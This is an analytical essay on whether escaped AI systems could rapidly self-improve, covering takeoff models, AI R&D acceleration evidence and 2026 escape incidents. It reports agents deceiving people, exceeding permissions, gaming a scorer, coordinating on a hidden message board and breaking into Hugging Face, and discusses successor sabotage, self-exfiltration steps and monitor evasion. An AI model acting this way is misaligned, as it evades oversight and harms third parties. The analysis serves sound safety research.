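They estimate about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, within a single year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. To illustrate this, they use estimates by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Six years of progress might turn 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times as fast as before. A gain like that would overwhelm any plan that defenders had made for the original system. But the forecast assumes that the developer never pauses to understand what is happening or to check that it is safe.

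Davidson and Houlden call their model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* a back-of-the-envelope calculation. A commenter on the LessWrong version warns that the formal presentation could make guesses look like evidence, and points out that half the inputs to one important estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for the value of λ, which they set at 0.6. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes much of the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. The estimates show that acceleration is a serious possibility, but they are too uncertain to settle whether it would happen, since a 60 per cent chance is not far from even.

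### The need for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use chips. Many copies of a capable AI might produce a thousand promising ideas a day, but if the company can test only ten, the other 990 will have to wait. The two worked cases left out this limit on testing and assumed that thinking was the only input to research.

Davidson and Houlden's full model includes chips for experiments as a second input. They use α for the share of research progress that comes from thinking, which they set at 0.5, and r becomes λα/β. In the accelerating case above, this lowers r from 2 to 1, so every doubling takes four months and the explosion never happens. Their median value of 1.2 for r already includes this correction.

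The result also depends on how far extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is high, a developer short of chips can compensate with more researchers, for example by designing smaller and better experiments, but if it is low, additional researchers soon have nothing useful to do. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity from data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In its baseline estimate, chips and researchers are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop the acceleration. But if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest training runs, chips may remain a bottleneck even after AI does all the thinking. The data on chips and wages are also limited, and four companies are a small sample.

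Tasks that only people can do might slow the loop too. If a project takes 100 days and AI reduces 90 of them to nothing, the remaining 10 days of human work limit the speed-up to a factor of ten. To accelerate further, AI has to take over more of the remaining tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes this in the condition for an explosion. Growth accelerates if

λ × (the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ)) > β

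In this formula, η is how quickly effective computing power grows as the technology improves, μ reflects how quickly the share of human-only tasks shrinks, and σ measures how easily other tasks can replace them. Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β. If we use those values and set η at 1 and σ at 0.5, for example, a μ of 0.3 makes the left side 0.36 and growth accelerates. If μ is 0.1, the left side is 0.12 and growth slows down, however efficient the software becomes.

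Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that many kinds of friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. On this view, AI models become central to AI development, but adding more agents to a problem produces more repetition and waste, which would mean a low λ in the formula. The argument is plausible for today's agents, which often duplicate each other's work, but better agents might learn to coordinate. Davidson and Houlden also already allow for considerable duplication by setting λ at 0.6.

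Feedback loops also exist outside software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models progress in several research sectors at once, with higher economic output paying for further research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. Any plausible response to a known escape would take far less than six years. These loops also run through chip factories and the rest of the economy, to which a system in hiding would have little access.

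### A system on outside computers

A system that has copied itself out of its developer's control must pay for its own computers, keep them running, and prevent anyone from tracing them. *RepliBench*, a set of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides the task into obtaining resources, copying the model's weights out, getting the copy to run on new computers, and keeping it running for a long time. The researchers tested five leading models on 86 tasks. The models could start servers at cloud-computing companies, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy out weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass companies' identity checks on new customers and to set up copies that would run reliably. The researchers concluded that none of the five was yet a credible threat, but that models were improving rapidly.

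UK AISI ran the tests in a closed environment, with simulated payment and cloud services where possible. If a model fails at a necessary step, it probably cannot replicate on its own. Passing every test would not prove that it can, because in a real attempt it would have to complete all the steps in sequence, and the companies involved might notice. A model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of ten steps would complete all ten only 35 per cent of the time, if it had one attempt at each and the chances were independent. Models may also learn to pass the steps they now fail. In the institute's 2026 tests, an agent invented several identities to deceive a volunteer on a software project, and getting past a cloud company's identity checks requires similar deception.

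In a 2024 analysis of rogue replication, METR wrote that it had expected AI agents to struggle to earn enough money to expand, but changed its mind after looking at crimes such as business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. If agents captured 5 per cent of that market, they would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could then buy chips in shops or rent them through shell companies. METR found no decisive barrier to the agents growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers.

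According to the wiki's summary, METR's researchers disagreed about whether rogue agents with only the minimum necessary abilities would ever reach a dangerous scale, which they put at more than 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. If each chip cost $30,000, 10,000 of them would cost $300 million, before electricity and buildings. Every additional purchase would also give banks, chip sellers and the police another chance to notice. METR was studying whether rogue agents could survive and multiply, and a large population of copies can do serious harm without becoming more intelligent. To become more intelligent, they would need to do AI research in competition with companies that own far more chips.

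An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them perform at most about 10^19, or 1 per cent of what the cluster in Davidson and Houlden's example performs. The next table compares the two and assumes that fine-tuning takes 1 per cent as many operations as training a successor.

| | Developer's cluster | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (10^26 operations) | 28 hours | 116 days |
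| Training a successor (10^28 operations) | 116 days | 32 years |
| Software doubling time | 11 days | 180 days |

The doubling times in the last row come from Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up. A system with 1 per cent of the chips can run 1 per cent as many research copies and experiments. With λ at 0.6, its progress is about 16 times slower (100^0.6). The real slowdown is probably larger, because the calculation ignores the long training runs in the row above and assumes that the system can devote all its chips to research while it runs its frauds and avoids capture.

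An outside system could therefore improve its scaffolding and perhaps fine-tune itself, but it could hardly train a better successor. It might take ideas from published research, which would save it some experiments. If the developer kept training new models it could trust, those models would pull ahead of the escaped one. The escaped system's best chance of rapid growth would be to gain control of somebody else's large cluster, most obviously an AI developer's, by breaking in or by finding a company or government willing to cooperate.

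### A system inside the developer

A rogue deployment inside an AI company has the chips, research code and data close at hand. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report by Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to work first for the companies that developed them, because AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company could automate. Google was already using AI to write more than a quarter of its new code in 2024. Stix and colleagues also suggest that some systems might never be released outside their developer.

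Companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before releasing them, according to Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2025), which does not give an exact figure. This delay gives an internal system a lead over outside defenders. Stix and colleagues expect competition to give companies reasons to release less, which would lengthen the lead. They also say that companies could be using internal systems with incomplete safeguards, although there was no public evidence either way when they wrote.

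Acharya and Delaney write that a harmful internal system might start an internal rogue deployment, copy itself to outside computers, or corrupt the development of later models, which they call successor sabotage. None of these requires a wish to take over the world. Discussing METR's study of whether AI agents could already start rogue deployments inside AI companies, 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests a simpler motive: developers train models to solve a given problem by whatever means the models can find, and extra computing power helps.

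Unauthorised copies alone would not give the system a developer's rate of growth. If it secretly used 1 per cent of the cluster, it would have the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. METR's researchers disagreed about whether rogue agents with minimal abilities would ever get beyond that number, but a system inside the company would not have to buy any chips. Its secret research would still take about 180 days to double the software, the same as outside the company with equal computing power. If it took 10 per cent, the doubling time would fall to about 45 days, but people whose own experiments were waiting for chips would be more likely to notice.

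A misaligned AI system could gain a more capable ally through the company's ordinary research, which does not have to be hidden. If the system does much of the programming and testing for the next model, it might alter the training data so that the successor acquires its aims, or weaken the tests that would reveal them. The company would then train the successor on its whole cluster and put it to work on the model after that. The misaligned system would gain this ally as quickly as the company could build it, without stealing any computing power. Stix and colleagues are particularly concerned about this path. They describe "scheming" systems, which secretly and strategically pursue misaligned goals, gaining resources through their authorised work on AI research while remaining undetected and uncontrolled.

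The sabotage could fail. The misaligned system would have to give its aims to a more capable successor, and even its developers, who are far freer to experiment openly, do not know how to instill their own aims reliably. People or other AI systems might review its code. A successor trained on altered data might behave oddly enough for someone to investigate. It might also have aims that suit neither the company nor the system that altered the data, in which case the company would have another misaligned model, but the original system would not have gained an ally.

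Rapid improvement after an escape is therefore much more plausible inside a developer than outside. The main danger is that a misaligned system will benefit from research the company is already doing, and what it can do alone with hidden copies matters less. A system could also stay inside until the company had trained a more capable successor, then help that successor copy itself out. The copy would start out more capable, but it would then have the same shortage of chips as any other outside system.

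The developer also has far more power over an internal system. It can shut down the servers and stop the training of the successor, which no one can do for copies scattered across rented machines in several countries. The fast growth in Davidson and Houlden's scenario depends on the company never pausing its research, so a pause would end it. But a company that has not detected the escape has no reason to pause, and until it pauses, its own research will keep making the misaligned system's successors more capable.

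## How fast is AI capability growing, and does AI now speed up its own development?

By late 2026, the length of the software tasks that the best AI systems could complete was doubling about every four months. AI had probably begun to speed up research at the companies that build it. The best evidence for this comes from a single company, Anthropic, which withheld most of it from the public.

### METR's time horizon

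The four-month figure is based on the 50 per cent time horizon, a measure that Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of programming and machine-learning tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

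METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's results. In simplified form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50 per cent horizon (the task length at which the model has a one-half chance of success), and k is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which is always shorter. If k is 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of four hours.

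A horizon measures how difficult a task a model can complete. The model may finish much faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are tidier than most real work because each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. The people METR timed were new to each project, so somebody who knew the code would often finish sooner.

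METR's January 2026 table showed that AI models' time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later readings put the doubling time at about four months. METR updated its chart in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a doubling time of 3.6 months and a horizon of about one working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra. Over a year, a doubling time of 89 days multiplies the horizon by 17, compared with 10 for 3.6 months and 8 for four months.

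The newest time-horizon estimates are the least certain. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. If a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR's revised set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions include much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

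The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including tasks that some people had failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. If the human times were consistently too long or too short, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but this would move every model's horizon together and would not change the growth rate. The rate could still be biased because METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

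A more basic problem is that a tenfold increase in task length may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, while above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed the 30-minute mark by 2025, so this effect cannot explain their growth since then, but it makes earlier growth a poor baseline for judging whether progress has sped up.

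*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. If so, one can say that a particular score is growing exponentially, but not that general capability is. This is a good reason to be careful with claims that AI capability is accelerating. The problem matters less to a defender, who cares whether an escaped system can do specific things, such as pass a cloud company's identity check.

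### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering, however, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

The best score has risen steadily by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The technology writer Ramez Naam's rule of thumb for converting points to task lengths is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's figure. This only mildly confirms METR's figure, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

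Progress on the index sped up once, around 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can automatically reward correct ones. It found none on a fourth, a machine-learning test called WeirdML. A better training method can raise the rate of progress even if AI isn't speeding up AI research. If AI had begun to speed up research strongly across the industry, the rate should have kept rising after 2024, but on Epoch's index it has not.

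There are hints of a more recent change inside the companies. On OpenAI's own version of Epoch's index, OpenAI finds that its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which corresponds to a doubling time of 3.7 months. But OpenAI says its models score higher on its version than on Epoch's, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

### What the companies report about automation

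Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research that its model Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so errors the models share could affect the whole series.

Even a correct figure would not measure how much faster research had become. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, with all tasks done one after another, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead and many projects run side by side. It could be smaller if people have to spend time checking Claude's work.

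In September, OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. More detailed figures followed in November, which the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Between March and the autumn, the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose as follows:

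| Time the task would take a person | March | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved. The median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September. OpenAI's specialists said the main ideas behind its latest models had still come mostly from people.

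Naam thinks the companies' data refute the famous charts of AI progress. In September he thought OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. His November analysis finds growth, but far slower than forecasts based on METR's chart. He estimates that AI achieves 80 per cent success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from the capability index would give horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. If the gap stayed at 33 times, progress on real work would lag the extrapolation by only five doublings, or 20 months at the present rate. Naam also makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing.

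He and METR could both be right if agents quickly become able to do longer tasks some of the time while remaining unreliable at short ones. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's four figures, and treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, produces this pattern. The 50 per cent horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. If that took seven months, the doubling time was about five months, not far from METR's. The 80 per cent horizon grew only from 13 minutes to 16. The pattern is plausible, but the calculation is rough because it fits each curve to two points and extrapolates to tasks much shorter than those measured.

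Which of the two horizons matters for an escape depends on what the system is trying to do. An agent probing thousands of servers for a weakness can fail on most of them and still succeed, but one trying to stay hidden during a long research project needs to get nearly every step right. On this evidence, that ability is improving slowly.

Tests at Epoch support Naam's view that benchmark scores overstate usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index. But according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement under its safety rules, making it the first model OpenAI has released with that rating.

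### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews at the company and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

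The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes the unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

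METR is confident that training computation did not start growing faster, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, that share would mean AI alone made research about 1.8 times as fast. If the pace rose 1.4 times, the figure for all developers, the same share would give about 1.3. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. METR's finding about training computation only partly counters that explanation, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

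Reports from employees do not establish whether AI now speeds up its own development. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and an individual's speedup can differ from the company's. OpenAI more usefully asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their AI agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's people or 30 per cent of its computing power.

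Those answers imply a much smaller effect. If a team would be equally productive with the agents and only 60 per cent of its people, the agents have the same effect as multiplying its staff by 1.67. With Davidson and Houlden's median values for duplicated work and the importance of experiments, that would speed up research by about 17 per cent, and the answer about computing power would imply 11 per cent. The values are guesses, and staff may find it hard to imagine such a trade, but the answers would still be hard to reconcile with a twelvefold gain.

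Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from what METR published, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment. One reason to take that judgment seriously is that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates Davidson and Houlden used, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

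Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. METR's central estimates imply an acceleration slightly below twofold, so they do not clearly contradict that finding, but the margin is small. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

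A doubled pace of research could be a one-time gain from AI assistance, or it could be part of a feedback loop in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner. In September, Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback loops "not currently strong enough" for runaway growth. METR's later results weaken that judgment but don't overturn it, because they show a faster pace over one year at one company and cannot show whether the pace will keep rising.

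Even one doubling of the pace would matter to defenders. If the doubling time fell from 120 days to 60 and then stayed constant, a 90-day lead would amount to a factor of 2.8 instead of 1.7. With the hypothetical fourfold margin used earlier, the response window would shrink from 150 days to 30.

### Forecasts of takeoff length

The AI Futures Project estimates that about 18 months will pass between an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding and one that surpasses the top human experts. If that is right, an eight-day response would take up less than 2 per cent of the takeoff, and a 90-day lead would be a sixth of it. The forecast is about the length of the takeoff, so it could be correct even if the automated coder arrives much later than the group expects.

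The group's record so far is mixed. According to Naam, its original scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI completing tasks several months long by now, whereas METR's latest figure is about a week. Mowshowitz says METR's estimate of the research speed-up is several months ahead of the scenario. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also cites Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, who extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

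Todd extrapolates the trend in the first quarter of the work to the rest. But companies will presumably automate the easiest tasks first. The last tasks would include choosing research directions, which requires the kind of judgment the models were worst at in METR's November tests. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others are more cautious about dates in a September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion. They report that some tentative extrapolations show AI automating research projects that take several months by mid-2028. That milestone would be nearer the start of a takeoff than its end.

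People who expect slower growth give two main reasons. Naam argues that real work is messy and that AI is improving at it much more slowly than at tests. The second reason is that part of the recent pace may be temporary, because companies have raised the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and they cannot keep multiplying that share once it is large. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress within the next twelve months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in that conclusion.

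### Telling a fast path from a slow one

The clearest sign of a fast path would be a doubling time that keeps shrinking by more than the growth in chips, staff and spending can explain. If the next doubling takes four months, every later doubling on a slow path also takes four months. On a fast path like the accelerating example in the previous section, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. After seven months, capability has grown about fourfold on the fast path and a little over threefold on the slow one, a difference that would be hard to detect with measurements as uncertain as METR's. After a year, capability has grown 64-fold on the fast path and eightfold on the slow one.

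Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated provide an earlier test of takeoff speed. If Claude comes to lead half or three quarters of the company's research and progress stays near its present pace, people or experiments must be limiting it, and a slow path becomes much more likely. If the pace rises with Claude's share of the research, AI is speeding up its own development. Improvement on judgment tasks, and in the length of real work tasks that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time, would also be evidence for a fast path, because it would show AI taking over the parts of research that people still do.

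Outsiders would need results for unreleased models to apply either test in time. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If a company uses its best models for six months before releasing them, a fast path that began in January would first appear in public test scores in July. By then, capability inside the company would have grown about fourfold.

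## Have the AI systems that escaped so far been brought back under control?

Nobody has publicly reported an AI system that is still at large after the escapes of 2026. In the best-known case, the target cut the agents off within days and the developer shut their models down about a week and a half later. In many other cases the developer didn't find out until months later, presumably long after the agents' runs had ended. The agents do not seem to have been trying to survive or take power, and they would have been much harder to stop if they had been.

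### What internal agents could do in early 2026

The best baseline is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which predates the summer's escapes. It assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four. It assessed companies rather than individual models so that it could repeat the assessment periodically without waiting for a new model release.

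METR asked whether internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. Means are the harmful actions the agents can take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting an adversary's actions. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious steps to gain long-term power. The AI companies' monitoring varied in quality but had caught many instances of harmful behaviour. In a red-team exercise at Anthropic, a METR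 researcher playing a misbehaving AI got past the monitors with modest effort, but METR thinks current models would find this very hard.

METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. This suggests that the companies could have verified and stopped a rogue deployment fairly quickly once they were looking for it, but it doesn't show how soon they would have detected a small one.

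The companies had some influence over what METR published. They could withdraw from the exercise without public notice and redact non-public information about themselves. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not think especially relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. In November, OpenAI announced that METR would also run two internal assessments there, on alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These assessments will examine OpenAI in more depth, but they cannot update the comparison of four companies because they cover only one.

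### The response to the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face began less than four months after METR's assessment period ended, and its origins go back to May. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training runs had tasks that depended on files they could not reach, and they began leaving one another notes on an internal server that supplied software packages. By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at about the same time, and a series of alerts and partial responses followed.

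| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the package server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows a server outage that the agents caused; OpenAI takes the server offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
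| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to a further break-in within its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack and begins containment |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports the model family responsible shut down |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version that it had overlooked |

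The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did not know either when it made its customer enquiry on 17 July. The companies made the connection only on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced.

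Counting from 8 July, OpenAI took 11 days to detect the escape, one more to connect it to Hugging Face, and three more to shut down the models. The full response took 15 days, or 21 if the overlooked version counts. Hugging Face was faster: according to its timeline, as relayed by Dubach, the first trace it recovered dates from 9 July, and it cut off access four days later, two days after the agents entered its production systems.

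The escape could also be dated to 26 May, when agents first got onto the internet through the package server. Counted from then, the response took 58 days, even though OpenAI staff had seen some of the activity almost from the start. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see the significance of agents communicating with one another. Most of the delay therefore came from failing to recognise what the activity meant, which is as much a part of verification as of detection.

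OpenAI's first attempt at recovery also failed. On 5 and 6 July it took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had used. The day after tests resumed, agents were on the internet again and had set up a new message board. OpenAI had closed particular routes, but agents with the same training and similar tasks looked for others. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Gruetzemacher's scheme includes threat neutralisation after containment to prevent agents from returning in this way.

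OpenAI moved quickly once it treated the problem as urgent. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. This fits METR's finding that agents could not withstand a high-priority shutdown. Repairs took longer. OpenAI began a full rebuild of the affected computing cluster, and Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences, according to California's legal complaint against OpenAI, as reported in Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026).

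Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls such events significant losses of control. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes him as saying that agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. This is a fair description of the days before 20 July, but the episode does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control.

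### What the agents wanted and what stopped them

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the other agents.

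Many of the agents had been given an impossible task by mistake, because nobody could break into the target software in the way the task required. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the code that counted as proof of success on any task. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the code. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the code.

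The attack had mostly subsided before Hugging Face ended it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs stopped at the same time, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. The remaining agents had found little that would help them fool the scorer, and many stopped pursuing Hugging Face. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI was running the agents on its own computers and could have stopped them at any time, but it did not yet know about the attack.

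This means the attack does not fit neatly within METR's definition of a rogue deployment. OpenAI had started the agents and knew they were running, but it did not know what they were doing. The attack is also limited evidence about recovery, because OpenAI owned the computers and the agents had no protection against somebody ending their test. METR's finding about high-priority shutdowns has still not been tested against a system that had prepared for one.

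### How long other escapes went unnoticed

OpenAI found its part in the Hugging Face attack quickly compared with other cases. By mid-October its public list contained 19 incidents, the earliest from January. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. In one, on 26 June, a model used a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment to complete its task. OpenAI discovered this in September. In another, which OpenAI rated critical, a model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The AI system grading the model's work did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem.

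Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all during evaluations that accidentally had internet access, according to Hindustan Times. One model confused a real business with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. The Anadolu Agency reported that the first three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, came from evaluations dating back to April. The oldest of those breaches therefore took at least three months to become public, and Anthropic may have known about it for part of that time.

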